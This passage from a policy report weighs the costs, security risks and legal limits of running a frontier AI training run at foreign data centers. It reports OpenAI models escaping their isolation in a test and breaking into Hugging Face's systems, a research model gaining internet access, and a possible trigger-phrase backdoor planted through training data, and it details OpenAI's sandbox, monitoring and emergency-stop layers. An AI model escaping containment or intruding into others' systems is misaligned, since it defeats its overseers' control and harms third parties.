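These projects are small partly because most depend on volunteers or small companies that can't gather enough chips. Epoch AI concludes that training over the internet is probably technically feasible at frontier scale, but that such networks are unlikely to gather the necessary computing this decade. A frontier developer that could rent several large data centers would have far more computing to work with. It may also develop distributed training methods anyway. Frontier runs are getting longer, and Epoch AI expects their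 length to reach its economic limit around 2027. Spreading runs across more clusters is one way to keep growing after that.

### Combining foreign sites

Splitting the run across the small foreign sites that are already operating helps little. Together, CoreWeave's site in Norway and the one in Melbourne have about 97,000 H100e. They would need 260 days for the reference run, which is already at the limit of what makes economic sense, and the expected slowdown from using two sites would increase this to almost 300 days.

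It could help more in Johor, where outsiders don't know whether the buildings share a network. A developer could treat four of them as separate sites and accept a run of about 130 days. But the buildings are close together, and at Epoch AI's prices 10 km of new fibre would cost only about $600,000. Connecting them with fibre would make more sense if the owner and tenants agreed.

Splitting a run across sites would help most with a run of one million H100e, which no single foreign site can host. Johor, Narvik and the first phase of Stargate UAE would together have about 1.1 million H100e once Narvik and the UAE site open. After accounting for the loss from splitting the run three ways, they could finish it in about 112 days, compared with 171 days for Johor alone.

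The developer would have to rent all three sites in full at the same time, and other companies already seem to have claimed much of their capacity.

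## Security of a training run abroad

A developer that trains abroad keeps its most valuable files in another country for the length of the run. In an August 2026 paper on overseas AI data centers, Brookings describes four risks of doing so: theft or sabotage, the host state's legal powers, long-term dependence on the host, and physical attack. The paper sets out a research plan and leaves estimates of each risk's likelihood to later papers.

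### The four risks, abroad and at home

Theft and sabotage usually happen in secret. A technician working for a foreign intelligence service might copy the weights, or tamper with the cooling so that the chips fail. A subtler saboteur could alter the training data so that the finished model misbehaves whenever its input contains a certain phrase.

A host government can use its legal powers openly. A court might order the data center's operator to hand over stored files, or a ministry might order it to halt the run. Brookings points out that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence frameworks, which don't always fit American interests.

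Relying on data centers in another country gives its government leverage over developers, even if it never accesses their files. If American developers did most of their training in one Gulf state, its government could threaten to cut off their electricity during a trade dispute, and they would need years to rebuild elsewhere. Brookings loosely compares this dependence to the concentration of advanced chip manufacturing in Taiwan, and adds that the United States might have to take on new commitments to defend the sites.

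A physical attack may harm the host as much as the developer. The clearest example is Iran's drone strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf in March 2026. Even a host state that promises not to read a developer's files can't guarantee that it will stop every missile.

Only some of the security risk is specific to foreign sites. Hackers who attack over the internet face much the same defences in Abu Dhabi as in Texas if the developer uses the same software and procedures. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Washington think tank IAPS, notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed inside critical American networks undetected for months or years. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept model weights on researchers' laptops.

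Moving a training run abroad changes who can get into the building, who repairs the machines and which country's police investigate a break-in. IAPS expects data centers outside the West to be especially vulnerable.

Dependence on the host country is barely a risk in a single 100-day rental, because the host could ruin at most one run. It becomes serious if the developer builds a site and comes to rely on it. The danger of physical attack varies more between foreign countries than between home and abroad. For example, a site in northern Norway is much safer from Iranian drones than one in Abu Dhabi. The host state's legal powers are the one risk that a developer takes on in any foreign country, because it becomes subject to a second government while remaining under American law.

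### What the developer has to protect

The weights are the most important thing to protect, because anyone who steals them gets the result of the whole run without paying for the chips, data or staff, and can remove any safeguards the developer built in. The training state is just as sensitive because it contains the weights.

The methods behind the model are also valuable, and they are harder to guard because they are spread across many people and documents. RAND, an American research organisation, published the standard work on protecting weights, *Securing AI Model Weights*, in 2024. In a later report, RAND applied the same approach to the methods and identified 44 ways an attacker could obtain them.

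Weights are easier to defend because the files are so large. IAPS notes that an employee could memorise an idea or pass it on in conversation, but could not do this with weights. The example model from the previous section has 10 TB of weights, which could be copied out over a 100 Gbit/s link in 13 minutes. If the data center limited all outgoing traffic to 10 Mbit/s, copying them would take 93 days, almost the length of the run. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would shorten this to about 23 days, which still gives the defenders time to notice.

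But such a limit would also stop the developer from sending a daily copy of the training state home, since each copy can be 80 TB. The developer would have to carry the copies out on drives or keep them on site, where a fire or drone attack could destroy them along with the cluster. A fast encrypted link avoids this problem, but security specialists have not settled whether any long-distance link can withstand attacks by the most capable states.

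RAND's 2024 report defines five security levels by the attackers that a system could probably stop:

| Level | Attackers |
| --- | --- |
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states |

A frontier developer that wants to protect its model from state attackers therefore needs SL4, or SL5 if a leading intelligence service makes the model a priority target. RAND warned that if AI quickly became more capable, adequate security would take far more investment than companies were on course to make.

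Work since then has mostly tried to turn SL5 into something engineers can build. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. It comes from a task force with more than 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI companies, data center operators and chip providers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The standard contains 43 controls and concentrates on buildings, hardware and staff, which take years to plan. The target date is 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to, provided they have made the early preparations.

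The US government is at an earlier stage. NIST, the federal standards agency, analyses threats and gaps and offers basic recommendations in its draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which was open for public comment until late September. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to go further.

A developer is unlikely to find an SL5 cluster to rent today, at home or abroad. IAPS judged that new AI data centers, including American ones, were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. So a developer that moves a run abroad now gives up less security than the recommended standard might suggest. That loss will grow if large American sites reach SL5 by the end of the decade and foreign ones don't.

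### What the developer would have to rebuild

A developer can run the training from home, but technicians have to make repairs on site. The reference cluster would break down about every half hour, and they would often have to open racks and replace parts. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists both sophisticated insiders and states among the attackers to prepare for. The developer could send its own technicians or have the local ones vetted, but its home government can check an American's background far more easily than a Johor contractor's.

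Hardware is harder to check in a rented cluster because the machines are already running when the tenant gets them, whereas a company that builds its own site can inspect parts as they arrive. Attackers can tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before they are installed, and IAPS considers Chinese-made components especially risky. The tenant also faces side-channel attacks, in which a spy measures a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys.

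Encryption gives only partial protection. Chip makers offer confidential computing, which shields data from other software and from the machine's owner while the chip processes it. But the commercial versions are not designed to stop someone with physical access to the chip.

Isolation from the internet has become a requirement for another reason, which is that the model itself may try to get out. In July 2026, OpenAI models got around their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Campbell (2026) reported in October that OpenAI said it was cutting off internet access for frontier model training. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the measures the company now uses from training to release.

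The most detailed account of that statement is in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article. OpenAI does not yet trust a model's good behaviour alone to prevent harm during training, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. It has three layers of isolation:

1. A sandbox limits which files, tools and networks the model can use.
2. A virtual machine separates the model's work from the computer underneath.
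3. A barrier around the whole cluster cuts it off from the internet.

OpenAI keeps testing these layers by having groups of its strongest models try to break through. It also monitors everything its frontier models write. If a model reaches the internet, the monitoring system alerts the security staff and stops the job. A central system called Control Room can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, before OpenAI made some of these changes, its monitoring detected within 15 minutes that a research model had gained limited internet access, but the job ran for another two and a half hours.

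Some of these measures would be easy to take abroad, since the sandbox and the monitoring are software. OpenAI leases most of its computing, so it must already apply its rules on machines that other companies own. The barrier around the cluster depends more on the landlord, who may control the network equipment and need a connection to manage the cooling or the servers. The developer would have to find and close every such connection before the run, including any that a neighbouring tenant uses.

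A foreign site also complicates the emergency stop. OpenAI designed its system to halt a frontier model's output if Control Room becomes unavailable. If Control Room stayed in the United States, a broken cable could halt reinforcement learning in Abu Dhabi, because the model has to keep producing answers during that training. To prevent this, OpenAI would need a second copy of Control Room on site, with trusted people to operate it.

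Mistakes in the isolation can cause long delays. After the September incident, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days while it investigated and added protection. The same interruption would lengthen the reference run by 11%. A developer is more likely to make such mistakes at a site it has just moved into.

OpenAI's requirements may also grow. Its September paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A developer using an unfamiliar foreign cluster would have to include evidence about the cluster, and would need the landlord's records and cooperation to get it.

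### The March 2026 drone strikes

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in retaliation for American and Israeli attacks. Drones directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and another landed near the third, in Bahrain. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from firefighting.

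AWS divides each region into availability zones, groups of data centers that act as backups for one another. The strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at the same time. According to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, customers' standard recovery plans failed because they rely on the other zones surviving.

Repairs took far longer than the training run a developer might want to host there. At the end of April, Amazon said restoring its operations would take several months (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). As of an update on 15 September, six and a half months after the strikes, AWS still could not restore access to its Bahrain facility or to one of the Emirati zones, and was working on the other two (Dalatey, *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not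 Restored*, 2026).

AWS advised its customers to move their work to other regions, but moving a frontier training run is much harder. A developer with a daily copy of the training state at home would lose at most a day of progress, but it would need another cluster of 253,000 H100e to continue. If it had gone abroad to avoid a rule at home, that cluster would also have to be in another foreign country.

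Amazon gave customers about $150 million in credits after drones hit its data centers in the Gulf, according to a Forbes report cited in Moneywise's *Amazon lost $150 million when drones hit its gulf-state data centers*. Ordinary insurance policies exclude war, so owners who want to be insured against it have to buy separate cover.

War cover quickly became expensive and scarce. According to Joe Peiser of the insurance broker Aon, quoted in Hoffman's *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (2026), a $100 million policy against war and terrorism cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million, or 5% of the insured amount, in early April. The most cover a data center developer could buy for one property had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million. *Middle East firms rush for war cover* (Business Insurance, 2026) gives a somewhat higher price estimate from S&P of 6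 to 8% of a property's value a year.

For a site like the reference cluster, the shortage of insurance matters more than its price. The site would cost about $7.6 billion to build, so the largest available policy would have covered a little over 1% of it. Before the war, an owner could have covered about 40%. If full cover had been available at Aon's April rate, it would have cost $380 million a year, or about $104 million for 100 days. A tenant would not normally insure the building, but the owner could raise the rent or ask the tenant to share the risk.

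Owners can harden a data center with reinforced walls, underground halls, jammers and air defences. Brookings warns that these measures are costly and may not work against sustained attacks by swarms of cheap drones, or against strikes on the power supply outside the site. Iran has since threatened Stargate UAE as well, and Emirati officials are revising the plans for the wider campus, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026).

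### Whether shared buildings help spies

Shah and Feldman (2026) argue in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that colocation makes espionage much easier because tenants share a building. Shah worked on national security at the Commerce Department, and Feldman was an AI engineer in several federal agencies.

Shah and Feldman describe how an American company might train a model a few inches from the servers of a Chinese company that has to obey Beijing's intelligence laws. Short-term local contractors often come in to swap servers. A tenant or technician with regular access could plant a listening device or replace a part with an altered one. Flaws in virtual machines, chips and cooling controls also sometimes let one tenant see or disrupt another's work. Shah and Feldman accept that tampering can happen anywhere, but think it is much easier overseas, where American regulators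 have little reach.

Tenants in Southeast Asia often can't choose their neighbours, because few sites have vacancies and landlords rarely disclose who their other customers are.

The argument is plausible, but Shah and Feldman cite no case in which a spy stole a model from the next rack. The danger also seems smaller for a very large run, since by their figures colocation accounts for more than 90% of public data centers but only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. At DayOne's campus in Johor, the reference run would fill at least four buildings, so the nearest Chinese servers would be in another building. The buildings might still share contractors, power and cooling systems.

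A smaller run is more exposed because it could easily share a hall with other tenants. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would fill only about a third of one of the newer buildings in Johor.

The abandoned US AI Diffusion Rule would also have specified how data centers had to protect weights, including by keeping them on separate servers from other companies' data. Shah and Feldman want regulators to set minimum standards for access, staff screening and hardware checks at data centers within their jurisdiction. They say companies using data centers abroad should at least find out who the other tenants are.

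### American operators, contracts and host guarantees

The reply to the argument about spies is that the right operator, landlord and host country can make a foreign site much safer. Brookings says the risks depend on whether an American or foreign cloud company runs the site, what work is done there, and how closely the host country's aims match those of the United States. It also expects technical, contractual and diplomatic measures to reduce some of these risks.

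An American operator can use the same vetting, monitoring and repair procedures that it uses at home, and the US government can hold it responsible if it fails. Using an American operator helps most against theft and sabotage. It helps less against the host state, which still has authority over the building and the local staff. An American operator may also attract attackers. AWS owned the data centers that Iran hit, and Iranian state media justified the attack in Bahrain by saying the site supported American military and intelligence operations.

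A contract with the landlord can give the developer sole use of a building, the right to inspect it and a say over who enters. But it can't limit the host government's powers, and compensation for a breach wouldn't undo the theft of model weights.

A host government could promise not to demand access to the weights or interrupt a run. The United Arab Emirates has already made a different commitment, agreeing to cut its AI ties with China in return for American chips. A host is more likely to keep such promises if it wants more chips or investment later, so they protect a developer better in a long relationship than in a single 100-day rental.

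The table gives the likely cost and delay from each safeguard. The construction figures come from Moneywise's summary of the Forbes report, which puts the cost of a data center without its equipment at $12 million per megawatt, or $2.4 billion for 200 MW.

| Safeguard | Added cost | Added time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fences, gatehouses and vehicle barriers | $5–20 million a site | little, if the owner includes them from the start |
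| Advanced security measures | up to 5% of construction, or $120 million for 200 MW | little, if the owner includes them from the start |
| American operator | no public figure | none where one already runs the site |
| Sole use of buildings | little for the reference run; three to four times the space for a 10²⁶ FLOP run in Johor | until existing tenants leave |
| Host-government guarantees | mostly the cost of waiting | perhaps six months, judging by the Gulf chip deal |
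| SL5 | no public figure | years of planning, then up to six months to switch on |

Delay could easily cost more than the security measures. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100 MW American data center loses $178 million of its life-cycle value (the present value of its expected earnings minus its costs) if it opens three months late, and $353 million if it opens six months late. If those losses grow in proportion to size, six months of negotiation would cost a 200 MW site about $700 million, nearly six times as much as the advanced security measures. As with export licences, an owner can avoid most of that cost by negotiating during construction.

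The developer may also settle for less security than its government would want. IAPS points out that companies underinvest in security because they don't bear all the harm from a breach. If China obtained a frontier model's weights, the developer would lose sales and part of its lead, but the United States would also have to deal with whatever China did with the model.

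## Price differences and the break-even point

At an American site, the computing for the reference run would cost the cluster's owner about $470 million. At most plausible foreign sites the cost would be within about 20% of that, because chips make up most of it and sell for similar prices everywhere. A developer that wants a cluster for only 100 days may pay several times as much, but that premium comes from the short lease and would apply in the United States too. Whether a move is worthwhile depends mainly on how long the rule would delay the model at home and how long the developer would wait for a cluster abroad.

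### What a data center is worth in ten countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues fed their building times into a financial model of a 100 MW data center. The model gives the site's life-cycle value in four European countries (Britain, Finland, France and Germany) and six others: the United States, Canada, the Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. The calculation for each country goes like this:

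1. Estimate the cost of building the site. Construction costs differ by country, but chips cost the same everywhere.
2. Estimate its income. Each Blackwell chip rents for $10 an hour at first and is busy 70% of the time.
3. Subtract electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes for twelve years, with new chips every four.
4. Add a value for the site at the end, equal to eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation.
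5. Discount everything by about 6% a year after inflation, because money that arrives later is worth less.

An American site comes out at roughly $10 billion. The next table shows how much of that the owner would lose if one thing changed.

| Change at the American site | Loss in life-cycle value ($ million) |
| --- | --- |
| It opens a year late | 543 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 441 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
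| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| On-site gas turbines cost twice as much | 168 |
| Owners can no longer deduct equipment costs upfront | 61 |
| The climate is hot instead of cool | 60 |
| Modest tariffs on servers | 43 |

Here, "moderate tariffs" means a 20% tariff on servers assembled in Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of the increase, and "modest tariffs" means a 5% tariff. Both are hypothetical for now. The Trump administration's 25% chip tariffs, imposed in January 2026, exempt chips for American data centers, so a developer saves nothing on tariffs by training abroad.

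A site in the Emirates is worth 3.5% (about $350 million) more than the same site in the United States. Speed probably explains only about a third of this difference, since the Emirati site opens two months sooner and a three-month delay costs $178 million in the model. Cheaper construction may explain some of the rest. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, which also compares 100 MW sites, lists higher building costs among the main disadvantages of the United States. But it also finds that energy is cheaper there and that total costs in the two countries are similar.

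War would eliminate the Emirati lead in both scenarios modeled by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In a short war, construction takes six months longer, everything except the computing equipment costs 10% more to build, and war insurance costs 0.5% of the capital cost each year. The Emirati site is then worth 1.7% less than the American one. In a prolonged war, construction takes a year longer, the cost increase is 20%, and insurance costs 1% a year. The Emirati site is then worth 7.8% less than the American one, and the Emirates fall to sixth place.

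Even the second scenario, a prolonged war, may assume too low an insurance price, since the broker Aon quoted 5% in April 2026. If that price lasted, full cover for a $3.8 billion, 100 MW site would cost about $150 million a year more than the scenario assumes.

### Limits of the model

A 100 MW site is half the size of the reference cluster and below the scale of frontier training. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think the results would be similar for a gigawatt site, because the costs of servers, networking and most construction grow in line with computing capacity. That is reasonable for costs but less safe for delays, since a gigawatt site is much harder to power from on-site turbines while the owner waits for a grid connection.

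The figures for delay are also uneven. A six-month delay costs $353 million and a full year only $543 million, because the model discounts money in yearly steps. When a delay pushes the chip purchase into the next calendar year, the discount creates a saving that partly hides the loss. The figures are therefore better for ranking problems than for estimating the cost of a particular month of delay.

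Revenue is the biggest uncertainty. A 5% increase would add about 8.5% to the site's value, more than twice the Emirati advantage. The model assumes the same revenue in every country, and its starting price of $10 an hour is close to what customers pay to rent chips without a long contract. Large customers with long contracts pay much less. At their prices, a site would lose less revenue from a delay, and electricity costs would matter more by comparison.

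The model also assumes twelve years of site ownership. A developer that wants to move one run is buying 100 days of computing, which is simpler to price.

### The cost of the reference run

The cluster would cost $7.6 billion by Epoch AI's estimate. Suppose that three-quarters of this goes on computing equipment, which the owner writes off over four years, and the rest on buildings, power and cooling, which last 15. The cost of 100 days is then:

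- computing equipment: $5.7 billion ÷ 4 × (100 ÷ 365) ≈ $390 million
- buildings, power and cooling: $1.9 billion ÷ 15 × (100 ÷ 365) ≈ $35 million
- electricity: 200 MW × 1.15 × 2,400 hours × $75 per MWh ≈ $41 million

The total is about $466 million. The factor of 1.15 covers cooling and other overhead, and the American price in the Carnegie model is $75 per MWh, or 7.5 cents per kWh.

Epoch AI has put the equipment share at about two thirds, which would give a capital cost of $393 million, compared with $425 million here. Bank of America, as cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, has put it at 80%, which would give $444 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used a higher price of $44 billion per gigawatt, which would give about $462 million.

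A separate calculation supports the total. Epoch AI estimates that a large American AI data center costs $8.5 million per megawatt each year, which for 200 MW and 100 days also comes to $466 million. The exact match is luck, since Epoch AI's estimate includes staff, maintenance and the cost of capital, which the simple sum leaves out, but spreads the cost of the chips over more than four years. The total is also consistent with past runs. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run to date in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4.

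The cost depends more on how long the chips stay useful than on which country they are in. Epoch AI finds that its annual cost estimate would rise to about $13 million per megawatt if the equipment lasted three years and fall to about $7 million if it lasted seven. The reference run would cost $712 million at the higher rate and $384 million at the lower one.

Only a small part of the cost varies between countries. KPMG's *Benchmarking capex and opex in the global data centre market* (2026) finds that construction, not equipment, accounts for most regional differences in capital cost. If buildings, power and cooling cost 50% more abroad, the reference run would cost $17 million more, or less than 4%.

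McKinsey's *Colocation data centers* compares five locations on the combined lifetime cost of buildings, power equipment and electricity, excluding servers. Eastern China is the cheapest at roughly $200 per MWh of electricity used, and London is the most expensive at almost $380. The reference run would use 552,000 MWh, so these costs would be about $100 million higher in London than in eastern China.

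### Electricity prices

Halving the price of power would cut the cost of the reference run by only 4.4%, though data center companies often talk about cheap power.

| Electricity price | Cents per kWh | Electricity for the run ($ million) | Change in total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | 0 | 0 | −8.9% |
| Half the American price | 3.75 | 21 | −4.4% |
| United States, Carnegie model | 7.5 | 41 | none |
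| United States, Epoch AI | 8.34 | 46 | +1.0% |
| Emirates, business tariff | 8.2–9.5 | 45–52 | +0.8% to +2.4% |
| United Kingdom, three times the American price | 22.5 | 124 | +18% |

The Emirati tariff comes from 0xkaz's personal blog, which notes that large data centers negotiate their own contracts. Introl's *The Middle East's trillion-dollar bet on AI infrastructure*, a vendor's article, says low tariffs give the Gulf a cost advantage, while GovAI finds American energy cheaper. This disagreement hardly matters for a single run, since even a two-cent difference comes to only $11 million.

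Northern Norway has abundant hydropower and a cool climate that reduces the need for cooling. But even free electricity there would save a developer only $41 million on the reference run. The developer would lose that much if the model came out a few days or weeks late, depending on how much the model earns.

British power, at three times the American price, would add $83 million to the cost of the run. Running a 200 MW site at full power all year would cost about $300 million more in Britain than in the United States. The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Secures Former OpenAI "Stargate" Site in Norway for AI Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI cited high energy costs and regulatory uncertainty when it paused its Stargate UK project.

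In the Gulf, war insurance could easily cost more than electricity. Full cover at Aon's April rate would have added 22% to the cost of the run.

### Rental prices

A developer that rents pays the market price, which includes the owner's profit. Two five-year contracts with Microsoft give an idea of it.

IREN, a cloud company, is providing Microsoft with 200 MW of Blackwell chips in Childress, Texas, for about $9.7 billion. The reference cluster has the same IT power. Once the site is complete, the contract should bring IREN about $1.94 billion a year, or $531 million for 100 days.

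The other site is in Narvik. Aker (2025), a Norwegian investment company, announced a contract with Microsoft worth about $6.2 billion, and Nscale (2025), its partner, says it covers about 52,000 chips. Microsoft is therefore paying around $119,000 per chip over five years, or $2.72 an hour. At that rate, using 100,000 chips for 100 days would cost $653 million.

Narvik's apparently higher price is hard to compare with Childress's because the Narvik price is per chip, the Childress price is per megawatt, and the newest Blackwell chips use more power than earlier ones. It is fairer to compare Nscale's own contracts. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that Microsoft will pay Nscale up to $24 billion for about 200,000 chips in four countries, including 104,000 in Texas. If the $24 billion covers all of them, the average is $120,000 per chip, almost the same as in Narvik.

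Public cloud prices also differ little between countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compared what Google and Amazon charged in January 2026 for chips of the H100's generation. Prices in most of the countries in their model were within a 10% band, though South Korea's were 23% higher. These prices were for running models, not training them, so they are only a rough guide. On a rental of about $600 million, a 10% difference would be $60 million.

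The length of the lease makes a much bigger difference:

| Arrangement | 100 days of the reference cluster |
| --- | --- |
| Owner's cost | $466 million |
| Five-year contract, Texas | $531 million |
| Five-year contract, Narvik | $653 million |
| No long contract, at $10 per chip-hour | $2.4 billion |

The last figure is probably too high, because such a large customer would expect a discount. It also uses a price from May 2026, while both five-year contracts date from autumn 2025, so some of the gap may reflect a general rise in prices. But an owner that rents out a whole cluster for 100 days has to find another tenant afterwards and will charge extra for that.

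Anthropic has shown that a very large customer can avoid a long fixed commitment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and that either side can leave with 90 days' notice. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that Anthropic gets all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 chips, and some capacity at Colossus 2. The price is therefore below $7.80 per chip-hour, by an amount that depends on how much of Colossus 2 Anthropic gets. A developer with such a lease abroad could leave soon after its training run, but the owner could also give notice on the first day and end the lease ten days before the run finished.

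A developer could instead sign a five-year contract, which would cost about $12 billion for 100,000 chips at the Narvik price. If the developer was short of computing, it could use the cluster for experiments or customers after the 100-day run, and most of the $12 billion would replace other spending. Otherwise, it would be paying for a cluster that it didn't need for most of the five years.

### What safety rules cost

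Published estimates of compliance costs vary widely, and few concern frontier training. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might get around the EU's AI Act, cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some AI systems and an overhead of up to 17% of development costs. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) repeats the 17% figure and attributes it to Laurer and colleagues, who published it in 2021, before the Act passed and GPT-4 existed.

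For the reference run, 17% would be $79 million, well over a hundred times the other estimate. The lower figure is probably closer to the cost of paperwork, because the length of a risk assessment doesn't grow in proportion to the number of chips. Tests that use computing could cost more. If a rule required tests that took 5% as much computing as the run, they would add $23 million.

Official estimates of compliance costs may be too low. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* calls such estimates notoriously unreliable and tries using language models as simulated compliance officers. The estimates from Claude and Grok for a California rule on risk assessments were 400 to 580 hours of work in the first year, compared with an official estimate of 120. These simulations are also weak evidence, but even 580 hours at $500 an hour would cost only $290,000.

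These sums cover work and testing, but a training-stage rule could cost the developer far more by delaying training. The length of the delay depends on what the rule requires. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, would have required developers to have safety and security protocols and a way to shut the model down before they started training. A developer could prepare most of this while its previous model was still training, so the delay might be close to zero. A rule requiring an official to approve each run could easily delay training by months.

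### Idle hardware and a late model

A delay at home could cost the developer money because it might leave its cluster idle and would release its model late. The developer can avoid most of the cost of an idle cluster, although people often count both costs.

The reference cluster loses about $4.25 million of its value each day, whether or not anyone uses it. If it sat idle for six months, the owner would lose about $780 million. But under a rule on large training runs, the developer could still use the chips for smaller experiments or for its products, which already take up most of its computing. It could also rent them out. SpaceX did this with Colossus 1 when it moved its own training to Colossus 2, and in its prospectus it described the deal as a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". The Deep Dive reports that Anthropic uses the chips mostly to serve Claude's subscribers.

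This earns less if one rule frees up many clusters at once, because the extra supply would push rental prices down, but it would still bring in some income.

The late release is harder to avoid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues describe how a lead in AI compounds as a stronger model brings in customers and revenue and gives the company better tools for building the next one. They do not say what a month of that lead is worth to a developer, and the value surely varies a lot between companies and models.

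Two illustrative values for the cost of a month's delay, $100 million and $500 million, show how the decision works. The lower value is roughly what the Carnegie model implies for a 200 MW data center that opens late. A company that pays a single supplier $1.25 billion a month for computing must expect a great deal of revenue from its models, so delaying a much better model by a month could plausibly cost it $500 million.

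### The break-even test

Moving pays only if the rule costs more at home, in money and delay, than the move costs abroad:

M + vD > X + vW

M is the money the developer spends on complying at home, and D is the number of months the rule delays the run. X is the extra money it spends by training abroad, and W is the number of months it waits for the foreign cluster. The value of releasing the model one month sooner is v. Rearranging gives the delay at which moving starts to pay:

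D > W + (X − M) ÷ v

The next table covers the case where M is zero and the developer's chips at home do other work worth about $600 million during the run. X is then the difference between the foreign rent and that amount.

| Foreign cluster | Extra cost (X) | Wait (W) | Break-even delay if a month is worth $100 million | Break-even delay if a month is worth $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
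| Ready, at the long-contract price | $60 million | 1 month | 1.6 months | 1.1 months |
| Ready, at $10 per chip-hour | $1.8 billion | 1 month | 19 months | 4.6 months |
| Ready, at $10 per chip-hour, for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP | $140 million | 1 month | 2.4 months | 1.3 months |
| Building ready, chips need an export licence | $120 million | 7 months | 8.2 months | 7.2 months |
| New site in the Emirates | little, if the developer needs the site for years | 28 months | 28 months | 28 months |

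Moving to a ready cluster involves a one-month wait, which allows for legal checks on the data and tests of the cluster's isolation. If the developer can get the long-contract price, avoiding a rule that delays the run by two months is enough to make the move save money. Savings on compliance alone would not cover the cost of moving, because the highest estimate above, $79 million, exceeds the extra rent by only $19 million, and the month's wait costs at least $100 million.

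A developer with a very large cluster at home needs a stronger reason to move a training run abroad. One million H100e could finish the reference run in 25 days, so moving it to a cluster a quarter of that size would add two and a half months.

At short-lease prices, moving the reference run makes sense only if the rule causes a long delay or the model is very valuable. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs only a thirteenth as much computing, so the short-lease premium is small enough that a frontier developer could pay it to save a few weeks.

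**A cluster that needs a licence.** Here the developer has a finished building abroad but has to wait for permission to fill it with chips. The table assumes a six-month wait, based on the Gulf chip deal, and includes $63 million for the empty building. The wait causes nearly all of the break-even delay. If the developer had its own chips to send and could use either an Emirati subsidiary that already had approval or a building in Norway, the result would be close to that for a ready cluster.

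**A cluster to be built.** The table uses the fastest plausible schedule for the Emirates. The site may cost no more than an American one, at least in peacetime, so the break-even delay is the time it takes to build. If the developer had no use for the site after the run and couldn't sell it, the remaining $7 billion or so would make the move too expensive. If the developer had started building before the rule came into force, the wait would be shorter or zero.

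OpenAI's self-imposed 11-day pause in September 2026 was shorter than every threshold in the table. A three-month review before each large run would be long enough to justify moving to a ready cluster at the long-contract price. A one-year pause would also justify waiting for a licence, but not building a new site. A permanent domestic ban on runs above a certain size would exceed every threshold.

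The test leaves out the risk of theft or interruption abroad, and including it would raise all the thresholds. It also treats the value of a month as fixed, though much of that value depends on competitors. If a rule holds back every American developer equally, each loses less from a delay, because customers have no better American model to switch to. But the first developer to move its training abroad would gain a lead over the others, so each could have a strong reason to leave even if the rule does them little harm while everyone complies.

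## Whether the US government would allow it

The break-even test assumes that a developer is free to leave. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop a frontier company from leaving and probably would. The essay is about a company that wants to escape the US government's leverage permanently. Such a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and intellectual property, because the government could still enforce restrictions through any American cloud provider the company relied on. A developer that sends one run abroad moves much less, so only part of the argument applies.

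### The president's legal powers

Moving chips abroad would be an export, and the president can change what the export regulations cover without asking Congress. Redwood Research cites the restrictions on sales to Huawei, the Chinese technology company, as a precedent for using these powers forcefully.

One reader objected that frontier companies don't necessarily run their own data centers, so a company could move to Europe and keep using American ones without exporting chips. This is true, but the company would still depend on suppliers that the US government controls, which is what the company in the essay wants to escape. It would also still be subject to any rule on training in the United States, because it would still train its models there.

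The president's other power comes from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law. After declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreign country or citizen has an interest. Redwood Research expects this condition to cover frontier AI leaving American control, since past interpretations have been broad. Almost any move involves a foreign bank, landlord or government, so the president could use the act to stop even a company that moved no chips abroad. People who defied either law could go to prison.

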